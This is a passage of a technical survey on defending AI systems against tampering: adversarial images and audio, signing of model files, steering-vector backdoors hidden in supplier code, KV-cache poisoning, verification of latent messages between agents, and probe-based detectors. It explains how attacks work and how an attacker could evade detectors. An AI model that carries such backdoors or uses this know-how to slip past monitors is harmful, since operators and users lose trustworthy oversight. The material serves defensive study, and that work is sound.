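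Other attacks on images vary widely in how well they withstand defences. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports an average success rate of 43.25% across eight models when no defence was used. JPEG compression reduced this to 29.39%. Diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator, reduced it to 25.83%, but the attack still succeeded 54% of the time on one model. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) tested five defences, including compression and random rotation. All five weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely.

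JPEG compression hardly weakens some attacks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested images that disrupt two models controlling robots. Even with compression at quality 10, the robots failed in 90% of trials with one model and 100% with the other. Without an attack, they failed in 23% and 14%. The attack can make more than tiny pixel changes, so much of it remains when compression removes fine detail.

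A defence can also look stronger than it is when the attacker in a test doesn't know about it. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) examined attacks that distort estimates of how likely a model's answer is to be right. Five image treatments that take little compute either did not fully stop the attack or made the estimates less useful, even though the attacker had not prepared for them. The researchers also tried averaging results over several noisy copies of an image, which looked effective against an attack prepared on the undefended model but failed against one designed to defeat the averaging.

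Results for audio are similarly mixed. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) found that EnCodec, a neural-network audio compressor, stopped almost every attack. Ordinary noise reduction stopped attacks re-recorded from a speaker, but 70% of attacks still succeeded when the model received the original file. The attackers had not prepared for either defense, so the EnCodec result may not hold against attackers who had.

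Cleaning an input can severely reduce accuracy when the task depends on fine detail. *TransferBreaker* (2026) tested defences for fine-tuned versions of the speech recogniser Whisper on Portuguese. On clean recordings, the recogniser got 29.4% of words wrong with diffusion purification and 14.2% with a standard denoiser, but the error rate with the denoiser rose to 62.5% under attack. The paper's own training method did better overall, with error rates of 15.1% on clean recordings and 21.7% under attack, which suggests that changing the model can work better than cleaning its input.

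### Using altered copies to detect an attack

An operator can avoid most of the loss of accuracy by altering copies of an image and passing the original to the model. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) uses this approach against images that lead a model to plausible but wrong descriptions, which text filters tend to miss. It screens every image with a check that needs little compute and runs more compute-intensive checks only on suspicious images.

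The cheap check makes ten altered copies of an image x by cropping, masking, blurring and compressing it. The model's image encoder converts the original and the copies into vectors, and the system averages the similarity between them:

score(x) = (1/10) · Σ similarity(z(x), z(Tₖ(x))),

where z is the encoder's output and Tₖ(x) is the k-th altered copy. An ordinary photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to the encoder after mild blurring, so its score is high. An attack that depends on exact pixel values partly breaks, so the vectors move apart and the score falls.

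Kadvil and colleagues use only clean images to set the threshold, choosing the point where 5% of them are falsely flagged. The other 95% go straight to the model. For each flagged image, a small model describes the original and all ten copies, and the system compares the descriptions. If they differ too much, a larger language model combines them into one answer, leaving out details that appear only once or twice.

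This takes far less computation than treating every image, but each false alarm requires ten extra descriptions, an average of half a description per clean image. More importantly, the initial check relies on mild treatment breaking the attack. A border like the one that survived a one-pixel blur might keep its vectors close together and pass as clean.

### Model files and the code that comes with them

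A downloaded model is usually a directory containing the weights, the tokenizer, settings, a template for formatting conversations, and sometimes code that defines the model's layers. This code runs on the server, so it can alter vectors even if the weights' hash matches the one the publisher announced.

The embedding attack by Yuan and colleagues used a hook, a function that runs whenever a particular layer does, to change the embeddings on their way into the model. They recommend checking the hashes of model files and searching for hooks that change embeddings. The hash check helps only if it covers the file that contains the hook.

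PyTorch's traditional file format builds on pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens the file. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only numbers and a description of their layout, so a weights file can't run code in this way. Safetensors doesn't protect against code in a separate file or weights trained to misbehave.

Signing can cover the whole directory. In April 2025, a group from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released an open tool for this, announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). The tool computes a hash of every file and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the publisher signs. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the customer's software then checks that the signature belongs to a trusted publisher and that the downloaded files still match the manifest. Changing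 a single line of code in any listed file makes the second check fail.

What a signature covers matters more than how strong it is. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and surrounding code, which publishers often leave unsigned because they expect users to edit them. Signing everything and checking it when the model runs would block this attack, but the researchers found that this practice is rare on public model sites.

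Customers also have to verify the signatures. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. But under the procedure in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, a customer must download the signature and certificate separately and run a command. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that verification at the point of use remains mostly manual, although Red Hat distributes a tool that can do it automatically before a model starts.

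A system can still load unsigned code after it verifies a model. To start faster, vLLM saves compiled programs in a cache directory and later loads them without checking their integrity. Some of these files can run code, so operators need to protect that directory as carefully as the software itself.

### What a signature leaves unproved

A signature identifies the publisher and shows that nobody has changed the files since they were signed. It doesn't prove that the publisher is honest, or that a modified version is faithful to the original. People who run models on their own computers usually download a modified version, quantized to save memory by rounding the weights. The person who quantized it is often not the original developer, and can sign a tampered version as easily as a faithful one.

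One remedy is to repeat the rounding and compare the results bit for bit, but this requires knowing what software was used. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models in a popular format. None published enough information about the software used for an outsider to repeat the process. By comparison, outsiders can reproduce over 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system.

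However, Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight files exactly on a standard type of processor after supplying two missing settings for four repositories. Publishers could therefore solve much of the problem by recording more settings.

Approximate comparison is a poor substitute for exact reproduction. Different computers round slightly differently, and these harmless variations could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights. A targeted change to the embedding table also escaped the statistical tests. Exact reproduction would catch that change, but it would not help if the original weights were already malicious, because a correctly rounded copy would be malicious too.

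### A backdoor that code reviewers missed

When the publisher is dishonest, the remaining defence is to examine the code. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (July 2026), Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues tested how well people do this. They added code to several models that work with images and text. The code added a steering vector to the hidden states only when a chosen trigger appeared in the prompt.

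The trigger made two models refuse between 98.7% and 100% of harmless questions. A different vector made them label every harmful test image harmless, and another made them identify other makes of car as BMWs. Without the trigger, accuracy didn't change, so a customer who ran the usual benchmarks before deployment would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers gave 14 machine-learning practitioners the code for two models, each in a clean and a tampered version. Eleven of the participants were students and three worked in industry. They had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred, and the researchers did not mention security. Eight preferred the tampered version of one model, ten preferred the tampered version of the other, and none of the 14 raised a security concern.

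The researchers then warned them about a possible backdoor, described how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One person found it in one of the two models, and several others flagged harmless code.

The backdoor was hard to spot because it made up only 1% to 1.5% of each file, matched the style of the code around it and used ordinary mathematical operations. The participants judged the files by their structure, readability and apparent features, and the tampered code did well on all of these. In some ways their task was easier than a real review, because they didn't have to search a whole repository for the right files.

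The study gave fourteen people 20 minutes, so it can't establish what a specialist would find in a day, but it does suggest that a quick look by a competent colleague is weak protection. Where a trusted version exists, an automatic line-by-line comparison would at least direct the reviewer to the few lines that differ. It is safer still to load the weights into the serving program's own code for that type of model and refuse the supplier's code, though some new designs don't allow this. Briglia and colleagues point out that models from Microsoft and Salesforce, among others, require users to enable an option that runs the supplier's code, so a request to enable it is only a weak sign of an attack.

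### Detecting the backdoor while it runs

Briglia and colleagues also built a detector that looks for the backdoor's effect on the hidden states. Each layer normally changes a hidden state only modestly, so the states before and after it point in similar directions. A steering vector added at one layer can cause an unusual jump. For each request, the detector records the cosine similarity between each hidden state φ and the next:

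[cos(φ₀, φ₁), cos(φ₁, φ₂), …, cos(φ_{L−1}, φ_L)].

For example, a clean request might produce 0.95, 0.96, 0.95 and a steered one 0.95, 0.70, 0.95.

To decide which patterns are unusual, they used an Isolation Forest. This method builds many decision trees that repeatedly split the examples at random values. An unusual example tends to end up by itself after only a few splits, while a typical one takes many. The researchers fitted it to clean requests alone, which makes it an anomaly detector. (Other anomaly detectors score hidden states by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state lies from the average relative to the normal spread.)

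| | BLIP, searching for images | Qwen3-VL, answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity measurements per request | 12 | 108 |
| Backdoored requests detected | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 500 of 500 (100%) |
| False-positive rate | 9.93% | 2.6% |
| Trigger correctly identified | 94.0% | 99.8% |

For the last row, the researchers identified the word that contributed most to each alarm. For Qwen3-VL this was the trigger word, "image" or "images", in 499 of 500 cases, and removing it cancelled the alarm in 491. Identifying this word is useful because the false-positive rates are high for a busy service. A million harmless requests would produce about 26,000 false alarms for Qwen3-VL and 99,000 for BLIP. Reviewers couldn't examine each one, but they could look for a word that recurs among the alarms.

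The perfect score for Qwen3-VL is less impressive than it seems because all 500 requests triggered the same backdoor, which amounts to testing one attack 500 times. The harmless requests in the comparison did not contain the trigger word "image", so the test also doesn't measure how often that word would raise an alarm in an untampered model.

The detector can't rule out a backdoor before deployment either, because the backdoor doesn't show in the hidden states until someone uses the trigger. Briglia and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about the detector could spread the change over several layers, or shape it to keep neighbouring layers similar, but they did not test such an attack. A malicious supplier's code could also falsify the measurements if it runs in the same process as the detector.

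## Checking caches, retrieval indexes and vectors passed between agents

An operator who still has the text behind a stored vector can run that text through a clean copy of the model and compare the results. This check is stronger than any of those for outside material. To check a token's cached vectors, the operator also needs everything that came before the token, because the vectors depend on it. The comparison must allow for small numerical differences, since even two untampered runs rarely match exactly. When agents exchange vectors directly, there may be no text to run.

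### Why a cached vector can disagree with its text

Each layer computes its keys and values from the vectors that reach it. In the first layer, these vectors are just the tokens' embeddings, so the surrounding words don't affect the keys and values. By later layers, attention has mixed information from earlier tokens into the vectors, and the keys and values reflect it.

Suppose a help file contains the sentence "Customers may return goods within 30 days." One prompt puts it after "Current policy:" and another after "The following policy was withdrawn in March:". The sentence's tokens are the same in both prompts, but their keys and values differ from the second layer on. If a server saved the sentence's keys and values from the second prompt and reused them in a prompt without the word "withdrawn", the model might still answer as if the policy no longer applied.

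Prefix caching prevents this by reusing vectors only when all the preceding text matches. vLLM's hash for each block also covers everything before it, so if one early token changes, no block from that point on matches and the server computes new vectors. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) ran vLLM on requests that all began with the same system prompt of about 103 tokens. Each block held 16 tokens, so the requests could share the first six blocks but not the seventh, which also contained the start of each user's question.

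This rule is safe but wasteful. If two users ask about the same help file and one of them types a greeting first, the server can't reuse the file's vectors. Newer systems, including the commercial product LMCache, therefore reuse a chunk's vectors wherever its text appears in a prompt. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on accuracy with 200 questions and Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy was 73% without reuse and 58% when 30% of the context came from cached chunks. To limit the loss, these systems recompute some of each chunk's vectors, usually 10% to 20%, in the new context. Recomputing 10% brought accuracy back to between 63% and 68%, depending on how the system chose which tokens to recompute.

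### Contaminated chunks and the cost of recomputing them

When users share a cache of this kind, a chunk contaminated by one user's request can change the answers other users receive, even when their own prompts contain no malicious text. Zhang and colleagues tested recomputation as a defence and chose the tokens to recompute in two ways. One method combines the selection rules of two existing systems, and the other picks the tokens that receive the most attention from the user's question. The table gives overhead relative to the combined rules at 20%.

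| Share recomputed | Attack success, combined rules | Cost | Attack success, most-attended tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.0% | 1.00 | 49.5% | 1.15 |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.84 | 35.5% | 2.06 |
| 60% | 29.0% | 2.63 | 22.5% | 2.97 |
| 80% | 11.5% | 3.53 | 13.0% | 4.02 |

Using attention to choose what to recompute is clearly better when only a small share is recomputed. At 20%, it stops more attacks than the combined rules do at 40%, with much less computation. At 80% it no longer has an advantage, and more than one attack in ten still succeeds. Recomputing everything would stop the attack but make the cache pointless. The table also doesn't show the worst case, because attackers who prepared for recomputation raised their success rate by up to 19%, even when they guessed the server's method wrong.

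Deleting part of the cache works less well. Two published defences that removed half of it still let 79% of attacks through. One of them discards the tokens that receive the least attention, but contaminated tokens tend to receive a lot, so it usually keeps them. Methods that compress the cache to save memory also keep influential tokens, and attacks against them succeeded 97% of the time on average.

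It may be easier to stop contaminated chunks from forming. Zhang and colleagues note that their attack applies less to systems that process each chunk by itself before caching it, because another user's prompt then can't affect the vectors. Operators could also limit chunk reuse to one customer's requests and share cached data between customers only when the prefix is identical.

### Labels, access checks and checksums

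Cached vectors can be wrong for a request even when the prefix is identical, if the server computed them under different settings. Large services often add a second cache that many servers share. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, found that this shared cache may label entries by little more than their tokens, omitting details that each server's own cache records, such as the adapter and the salt. Accuracy fell from 94% to 64% when requests using different adapters shared entries, and incompatible vector formats reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks to zero. These failures can happen without an attacker, but omitting the salt also made it possible to identify 93% of prompts from response times.

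The proposed remedy is to include in the label every declared setting that affects the vectors or determines who may share them. A separate checker looks for settings that change the vectors without changing the label. In vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving program, the fuller labels eliminated unsafe reuse and preserved legitimate sharing.

*KVGuard* (2026) guards against a different fault, in which the server reads or writes the wrong part of the cache. It keeps a separate record of each block's state and checks reads, writes and transfers against that record. For example, it rejects reads of entries that haven't been written yet. It can't detect a harmful vector that was written properly.

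Vectors can also change while they sit in memory. Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated, in software, hardware attacks that flip single bits. Each stored number has 16 bits, and flips at 13 of those positions could change answers while almost never making them incoherent. In one case, the suggested labels for an atom changed from "Hydrogen" or "Helium" to "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". The damage persisted over thousands of later requests that reused the corrupted block. The experiments assumed that an attacker could flip any chosen bit, which nobody has demonstrated on a real cache of this kind.

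They propose storing a checksum when a block enters the cache, comparing it at each reuse, and recomputing the block if the two differ. This detects any single-bit change and has a negligible effect on speed. An intruder with write access could replace both the vectors and the checksum, so an operator worried about intruders should use a keyed hash and store the key elsewhere. Neither version detects contaminated chunks. The server computed those vectors correctly in a malicious context, and nobody has changed them since, so their checksums match.

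### What overwriting a cache does to an answer

A defender deciding how much of a cache to check needs to know how much of it an attacker has to change. Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, asked four Qwen 3 models about making espresso. While each model was answering, they replaced part of its cache with vectors from an explanation of how stars live and die. They tried 324 combinations of model, answer length, timing and extent of the change.

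In 64 of them, the answer changed topic, and in all 64 they had overwritten every layer. Changing only a quarter of the layers never had this effect. Some answers switched to stars at once and stayed there, while others later returned to coffee. In one run the model continued about coffee for roughly 800 tokens before it switched, so a monitor that examined only the text just after the overwrite would have missed the attack. Other overwrites produced endless repetition, which a reviewer would notice.

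In this experiment, a check on any single layer would have caught every change of topic. That may not hold for subtler attacks, because the test used one pair of topics and replaced whole stretches of the cache, whereas Briglia and colleagues' backdoor altered hidden states at one layer. Changing some layers also had smaller effects, such as a numbered list that reached item 8 and then restarted at item 6. A defender who can check only a few layers should therefore choose them at random each time.

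Some defences try to limit the damage without looking for tampering. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, tested three: clearing the cache periodically, hiding random entries, and averaging over time to smooth out sudden changes. Under mild corruption, LLaMA-2 7B and GPT-2 Medium both scored 60% with or without a defence. A third model scored zero even without an attack because of a fault in the set-up. The experiment therefore shows that the defences need little computation, but not that they work. Elsewhere in the study, stronger corruption cut a reading-comprehension score from 77.4 to 7.2, but the defences weren't tested against it.

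### Recomputing a sample of vectors

Recomputation tests the vectors themselves. The operator picks a stored vector, runs the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model, and measures how far apart the two results are:

error = ‖stored − recomputed‖ / ‖recomputed‖.

Suppose the recomputed vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. A stored vector of (3.01, 3.99) differs from it by about 0.3% of that length, which rounding might explain. A stored vector of (2.2, 3.4) differs by 20%, which is too much to be rounding error.

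The operator must also recompute in the right context. For prefix caching, this is the full text up to the block being checked. If a chunk can be reused anywhere, recomputing it after its original prefix would reproduce any contamination from that prefix exactly, and the check would pass. The operator should instead recompute it in the prompt that is about to use it, or by itself if that is how the system is supposed to store chunks. Zhang and colleagues suggest refusing to reuse a chunk when recomputation differs by more than a set amount. They did not test this rule, and the threshold could be hard to set because uncontaminated chunks also change with their context.

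Checking a random sample works well against widespread tampering and badly against a single altered entry. If a fraction f of entries is altered and the operator checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Checking 300 random entries has about a 95% chance of finding an altered one if one entry in 100 is altered, but only a 3% chance if one in 10,000 is. It therefore makes sense to also regularly check the entries that affect the most people, such as a system prompt shared by every customer. Cached entries for retrieved documents are good candidates too, because Hossain and colleagues found that corrupting the cached keys of these documents made answers less faithful to them, while corruption before retrieval had limited effect.

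Checking takes a moderate amount of compute because the whole text is already known. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model often processes known text three to five times as fast as it generates new text, because it can handle many tokens at once. Checking 1% of requests should take no more compute than serving that 1% without a cache.

### Allowing for rounding

Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can affect the total. Models often use bfloat16, a compact number format that can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If the computer rounds after each step, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because 257 rounds down both times, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The order depends on the type of processor, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model received the same prompt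 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always output the highest-scoring token.

Special software can make results identical on fixed hardware, so they can be compared exactly. Most services use mixed hardware, so they need a tolerance instead. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running the correct model on every acceptable kind of machine, recording how much the results vary, and using that range to set the tolerance. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each mathematical operation in the model.

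A wide tolerance can let an attacker's changes pass the check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that rounding differences grow with the length of the recomputed calculation. With bfloat16, they became too large for a meaningful guarantee, and attackers could exploit them. Shortening the calculation helps, for example by starting from a recorded hidden state and recomputing only the next few layers. The recorded state then needs its own check, because an attacker could alter it instead.

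Size alone is also a poor measure of harm, because a well-aimed change could do damage while being no larger than ordinary rounding error. Averaging over many tokens might expose some of these attacks. If rounding errors point in unrelated directions, averaging them over 400 tokens shrinks them to about a twentieth of their usual size, while a steering vector added to every token stays the same. An attack confined to a few tokens would still be hard to detect.

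### Methods from verifiable inference

Much of the research on recomputation comes from verifiable inference, which aims to let customers confirm that a provider ran the model they paid for. The strictest methods produce a mathematical proof of the whole calculation, but they are far too slow for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

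Other methods keep a small record of the model's hidden states for later comparison. Saving the final hidden state in full takes 8,192 bytes per token for Llama-3.1-8B. *TOPLOC* (2025) saves only the 128 largest values, once every 32 tokens. A verifier recomputes the hidden states from the text and checks whether the same positions hold similar values. TOPLOC uses one threshold for all models, and Karvonen and colleagues found that this threshold misses small deviations such as quantization.

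Activation-DiFR multiplies each hidden state by a random table of numbers to produce a much shorter vector, called a fingerprint. Similar hidden states have similar fingerprints, so the verifier can compare fingerprints instead of full hidden states. The method distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly using two output tokens, and needed 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods. The operator should keep the random table secret, because a short fingerprint ignores most directions in the hidden state, and an attacker who knew the table could confine a change to those directions.

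A related method, Token-DiFR, needs no record of the vectors, which makes it useful to an investigator who has only the logs. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the operator has logged the seed, a clean copy of the model can repeat the same random choices. The verifier runs the logged prompt and answer through the clean copy and compares two scores at each token, both including the random part:

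margin = score of the clean copy's choice − score of the logged token.

In the example of the two bids, suppose the log shows Halden as the best supplier. If the clean copy would have chosen Northgate by a margin of 0.01, rounding could explain the difference. A margin of 3.5 would suggest that something had altered the model or its vectors. Honest runs matched on more than 98% of tokens in the researchers' tests, so large margins stand out.

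Token-DiFR identified 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens and also caught incorrect sampling settings and simulated bugs. Steering is harder to detect because once a tampered answer has named Halden, a clean model may predict the sentences that follow, since they fit what is already written. The evidence could then be in a few decisive tokens, and averaging over the whole answer would dilute it. Karvonen and colleagues describe alternative scores that give more weight to rare large differences, and these would probably work better for investigating tampering.

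### Checking a retrieval index

Many services give a model access to documents through a retrieval index. The system splits each document into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a single vector. When a user asks a question, the same model converts the question into a vector, and the system retrieves the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector. Someone who alters a stored vector can hide a passage or make it appear in answers to unrelated questions without changing the document's text.

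The passages are still stored as readable text, so an operator can embed them again and compare the new vectors with the stored ones. Suppose a passage's new vector is (0.6, 0.8). If the stored vector is (0.601, 0.799), the cosine similarity is above 0.999 and nothing seems wrong. If the stored vector is (0.96, 0.28), the similarity is 0.8, and the passage has moved to a different part of the index.

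Checking a retrieval index is simpler than checking a KV cache because each passage has only one vector, and in most systems that vector doesn't depend on neighbouring passages. The operator still needs to record the exact version of the embedding model and how the system divided the documents. If the index stores compressed vectors, the recomputed vectors need the same compression before the comparison. The methods for verifying language models don't supply a ready-made tolerance, so operators should measure the normal variation by embedding a set of trusted passages several times on their own machines.

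Re-embedding every passage takes about as much compute as building the index. The operator can instead re-embed random samples continuously, but this can miss a single altered entry. Checking a keyed hash of each passage together with its vector takes less compute than re-embedding and can cover every entry. The operator should also look for vectors with no matching passage, because a check that starts from the documents will miss them.

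None of these checks detects a malicious document. If an attacker writes a passage designed to appear in answers to a certain question, its vector will pass the checks because it is correct, and the system will retrieve the passage as the attacker intended. The operator has to control who can add documents and compare the stored text with the approved originals.

### Why agents exchange vectors

A checker may have no complete text from which to recompute the contents of a latent handoff. Developers use these handoffs because converting an agent's work into words takes time and can lose information. *Vision Wormhole* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connected models from four families by passing messages through the part of the input normally used for images. Accuracy was 6.0 percentage points higher on average than when the same teams exchanged text, and the teams ran 1.69 times as fast.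 When Brito and Baquero used full caches as messages, the share of 7,405 questions answered exactly rose from 24.4% to 45.0% for the smaller of two models.

The vectors can enter the receiving model in several ways. An agent can pass on its KV cache, which the receiver uses as its own. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), the sender's final hidden states replace token embeddings in the receiver's input, between two special markers. When the agents are different models, a small trained network called a link usually translates between them. *Beyond tokens* (2026) warns that two sets of vectors can have the same dimensions but encode incompatible features, so checking the format can't confirm that the receiver will interpret a message correctly.

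Part of a handoff may still correspond to text that a verifier can check it against. In Brito and Baquero's system, each cache covered the specialist's prompt and then a few "latent thoughts", steps in which the model fed its hidden state back in as the next input without choosing a token. A verifier with the prompt could recompute the prompt's part of the cache. Brito and Baquero's direct attacks on the cache changed only the latent thoughts, so this check would have passed. Repeating the specialist's entire calculation would expose the change, but the verifier would need all the specialist's inputs and as much computation as the specialist used.

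### What an authenticated manifest proves

Brito and Baquero instead verify where the cache came from. The sender writes a manifest, a short record that describes the cache, and computes a code from the manifest and a secret key using HMAC-SHA256, a standard method. The receiver, which has the same key, recomputes the code and rejects the cache if the codes differ. Unlike signatures on model files, these codes cover data that exists for only a single task.

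| Recorded in the manifest | What the receiver can detect |
|---|---|
| Specialist's identity | A cache from a different agent |
| Session | An old cache sent again |
| Model | A cache from the wrong model |
| Hash of the written statement | A cache paired with someone else's statement |
| Shape and number format | Vectors rearranged or converted on the way |
| Hash of the cache's contents | Any other change to the vectors |

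In a replay of earlier experiments, the system accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 that had been tampered with. The replay used saved descriptions of the caches rather than every byte, so it didn't fully test the last row of the table. Smaller tests on actual vectors did, and in those the system rejected a cache when a single value had changed.

The receiver also needs a plan for when a check fails. On 100 questions, the team got 47% right with honest caches and 16% when one specialist's cache was malicious. Discarding the malicious cache raised the score to 45%, and replacing it with that specialist's written statement raised it to 46%. On a second set of 65 questions, the team got 33.8% right when the cache was discarded but only 18.5% when it was replaced with the statement. The better choice depends on the task, so developers should test both.

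A valid code proves that someone with the key approved this cache for this session and that nobody has changed it since. If several agents share one key, the code doesn't prove which of them approved the cache. Nor does it show that the contents are harmless, because a compromised specialist can produce a malicious cache and authenticate it correctly. Brito and Baquero tried to detect such caches by their unusual size, but this worked only against crude changes.

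### A watermark that accepts altered caches

*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) hides a watermark in the cache itself to try to protect the contents. The sender adds a small amount to some coordinates and subtracts it from others, in a pattern set by a secret key. A verifier with the key flips the signs back so that the changes add up. Without the key, the changes look random and nearly cancel. The verifier accepts any cache that scores above 0.01.

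The watermark reliably distinguishes caches marked with the right key from others. In 1,500 handoffs, the lowest score with the right key was 0.291, and the highest with a wrong key was 0.007. When the key also depended on the user's question, only one of 500 old caches passed as new. The watermark can also reveal that an agent in the middle of a chain discarded its input and made up its output, because the earlier agents' marks disappear.

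The watermark is much weaker against changes to a properly marked cache. One attack reduced the agents' accuracy on maths problems from 92.4% to 1.4% but lowered the average watermark score only from 0.307 to 0.302. Beheshti and Xu count these handoffs as detected because the watermark was still readable, but under their own rule the verifier accepts any cache that scores above 0.01. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, since honest scores vary by about 0.009. The manifest's hash would catch the same change if it happened after the sender computed the code. Neither method catches an agent that keeps its input, adds something malicious and marks the result with its own key.

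### Harm from honest senders

A handoff between agents can make a system less safe even when nobody has tampered with it. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, compared teams that exchanged text with teams that used trained links. They trained the links only on harmless tasks and left the agents unchanged. They scored each team from 0 to 100 on how far it complied with harmful requests.

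| Team | Text | Latent links |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Three agents in sequence | 3.2 | 31.7 |
| Two experts and a summarizer | 12.5 | 20.8 |

In the two-agent team, the probability that an answer to a harmful request began with a refusal fell from 0.84 with text to 0.29 with the link. This may be because training rewarded the links for completing tasks but never for preserving refusals. Every message in these teams was authentic, so all of them would have passed a manifest check.

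Retraining the links to penalise harmful answers substantially reduced compliance with harmful requests, including in teams with deliberately corrupted links. Again, the agents themselves did not change. Developers who add latent links should therefore test whether the assembled team refuses harmful requests, even if each agent has passed its own safety tests.

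## Probes that look for a known direction

Recomputing a vector or checking its hash requires something trustworthy to compare it with, which an operator often lacks. A stranger's photograph comes with no clean original, and an agent's latent message may not correspond to any text. The operator can instead examine the hidden states that the input produces, using a probe to check for one property at a time. Most probes are linear, meaning they measure how far a hidden state lies along one direction. They can work very well when the defender knows which direction an attack will use.

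### Building a probe

Suppose the purchasing department wants to know whether someone has altered its model to favour the supplier Halden. The operator first collects contrasting examples, such as a few hundred bid comparisons, each run once with an instruction to favour Halden and once with an instruction to be fair.

The operator then saves the hidden states at one token position, usually near the end of the prompt. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a vLLM plug-in that saves the hidden states of chosen layers for every prompt. The most informative layer varies between models. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found it at layer 2 of 32 in one model and at layer 38 of 78 in another. Developers therefore test each layer on examples they did not use for fitting.

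The simplest way to fit a direction is to subtract one group's average hidden state from the other's, as in the refusal example. Another common method, logistic regression, gives each coordinate a weight and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the hidden state, w holds the weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the examples that favour Halden and close to 0 for the fair ones. This can take surprisingly little data. With 256 training examples, a probe that Dong and colleagues built for another purpose reached an AUROC of 0.909 on unfamiliar tasks and attacks.

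Finally, the operator sets the threshold by running, say, 1,000 harmless comparisons and picking a value that only ten of them exceed, for a false-positive rate of 1%. This step needs no examples of attacks, so the operator can repeat it whenever the traffic changes. Running the probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the hidden state and the probe adds only one multiplication per coordinate.

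### How large a shift a probe can detect

Adding a steering vector shifts a probe's score, but scores also vary from one harmless request to the next. Fonseca Rivera and Africa work out the best possible detector for a simplified case. They assume that hidden states normally scatter around an average μ in a bell-shaped pattern, that steering moves the whole pattern without changing its shape, and that the defender knows the vector v. The detector with the highest detection rate at any given false-positive rate then scores a hidden state H′ as

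s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(H′ − μ).

Here Σ is the covariance, a table that records how much each coordinate normally varies and which coordinates vary together. Subtracting μ removes what is normal for the prompt. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot anyway, and multiplying by v measures how much of the remainder points along the steering vector. Engineers call this a matched filter. If the attacker adds v at strength α, the signal-to-noise ratio is

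α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

With a single coordinate, the ratio is the shift divided by the normal spread. If steering shifts the coordinate by 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.2, the ratio is 3. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.33, above the harmless average. Steered requests average 0.6 above the harmless average, which is about 1.36 standard deviations above the threshold. If their values follow a bell curve, the detector catches about 91% of them.

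The same calculation gives the detection rate for other ratios and stricter thresholds:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

With a ratio of 3, a probe detects most attacks at a 5% false positive rate, but it misses more than half at the 0.1% rate that a busy service may require. Doubling the steering strength doubles the ratio, so the detection rate rises steeply with strength. An attacker can steer more weakly to avoid detection, but weak steering often has little effect on the answer.

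Weighting by Σ⁻¹ can matter a lot. Suppose steering shifts two independent coordinates by 0.6 each, and their standard deviations are 0.2 and 2. The matched filter gives the noisy coordinate little weight, so its ratio is about 3. A probe that measures distance along the steering vector weights both coordinates equally, so its ratio is 0.6, and at a 5% false positive rate it catches only 15% of steered requests.

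A real defender also doesn't know μ exactly, because it depends on the prompt. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 among bid comparisons but 0.6 across everything the company's staff ask, the ratio is 3 with a threshold set for bid comparisons but 1 with a single threshold for all traffic. Separate thresholds for different uses of a model can therefore make the same probe much more sensitive.

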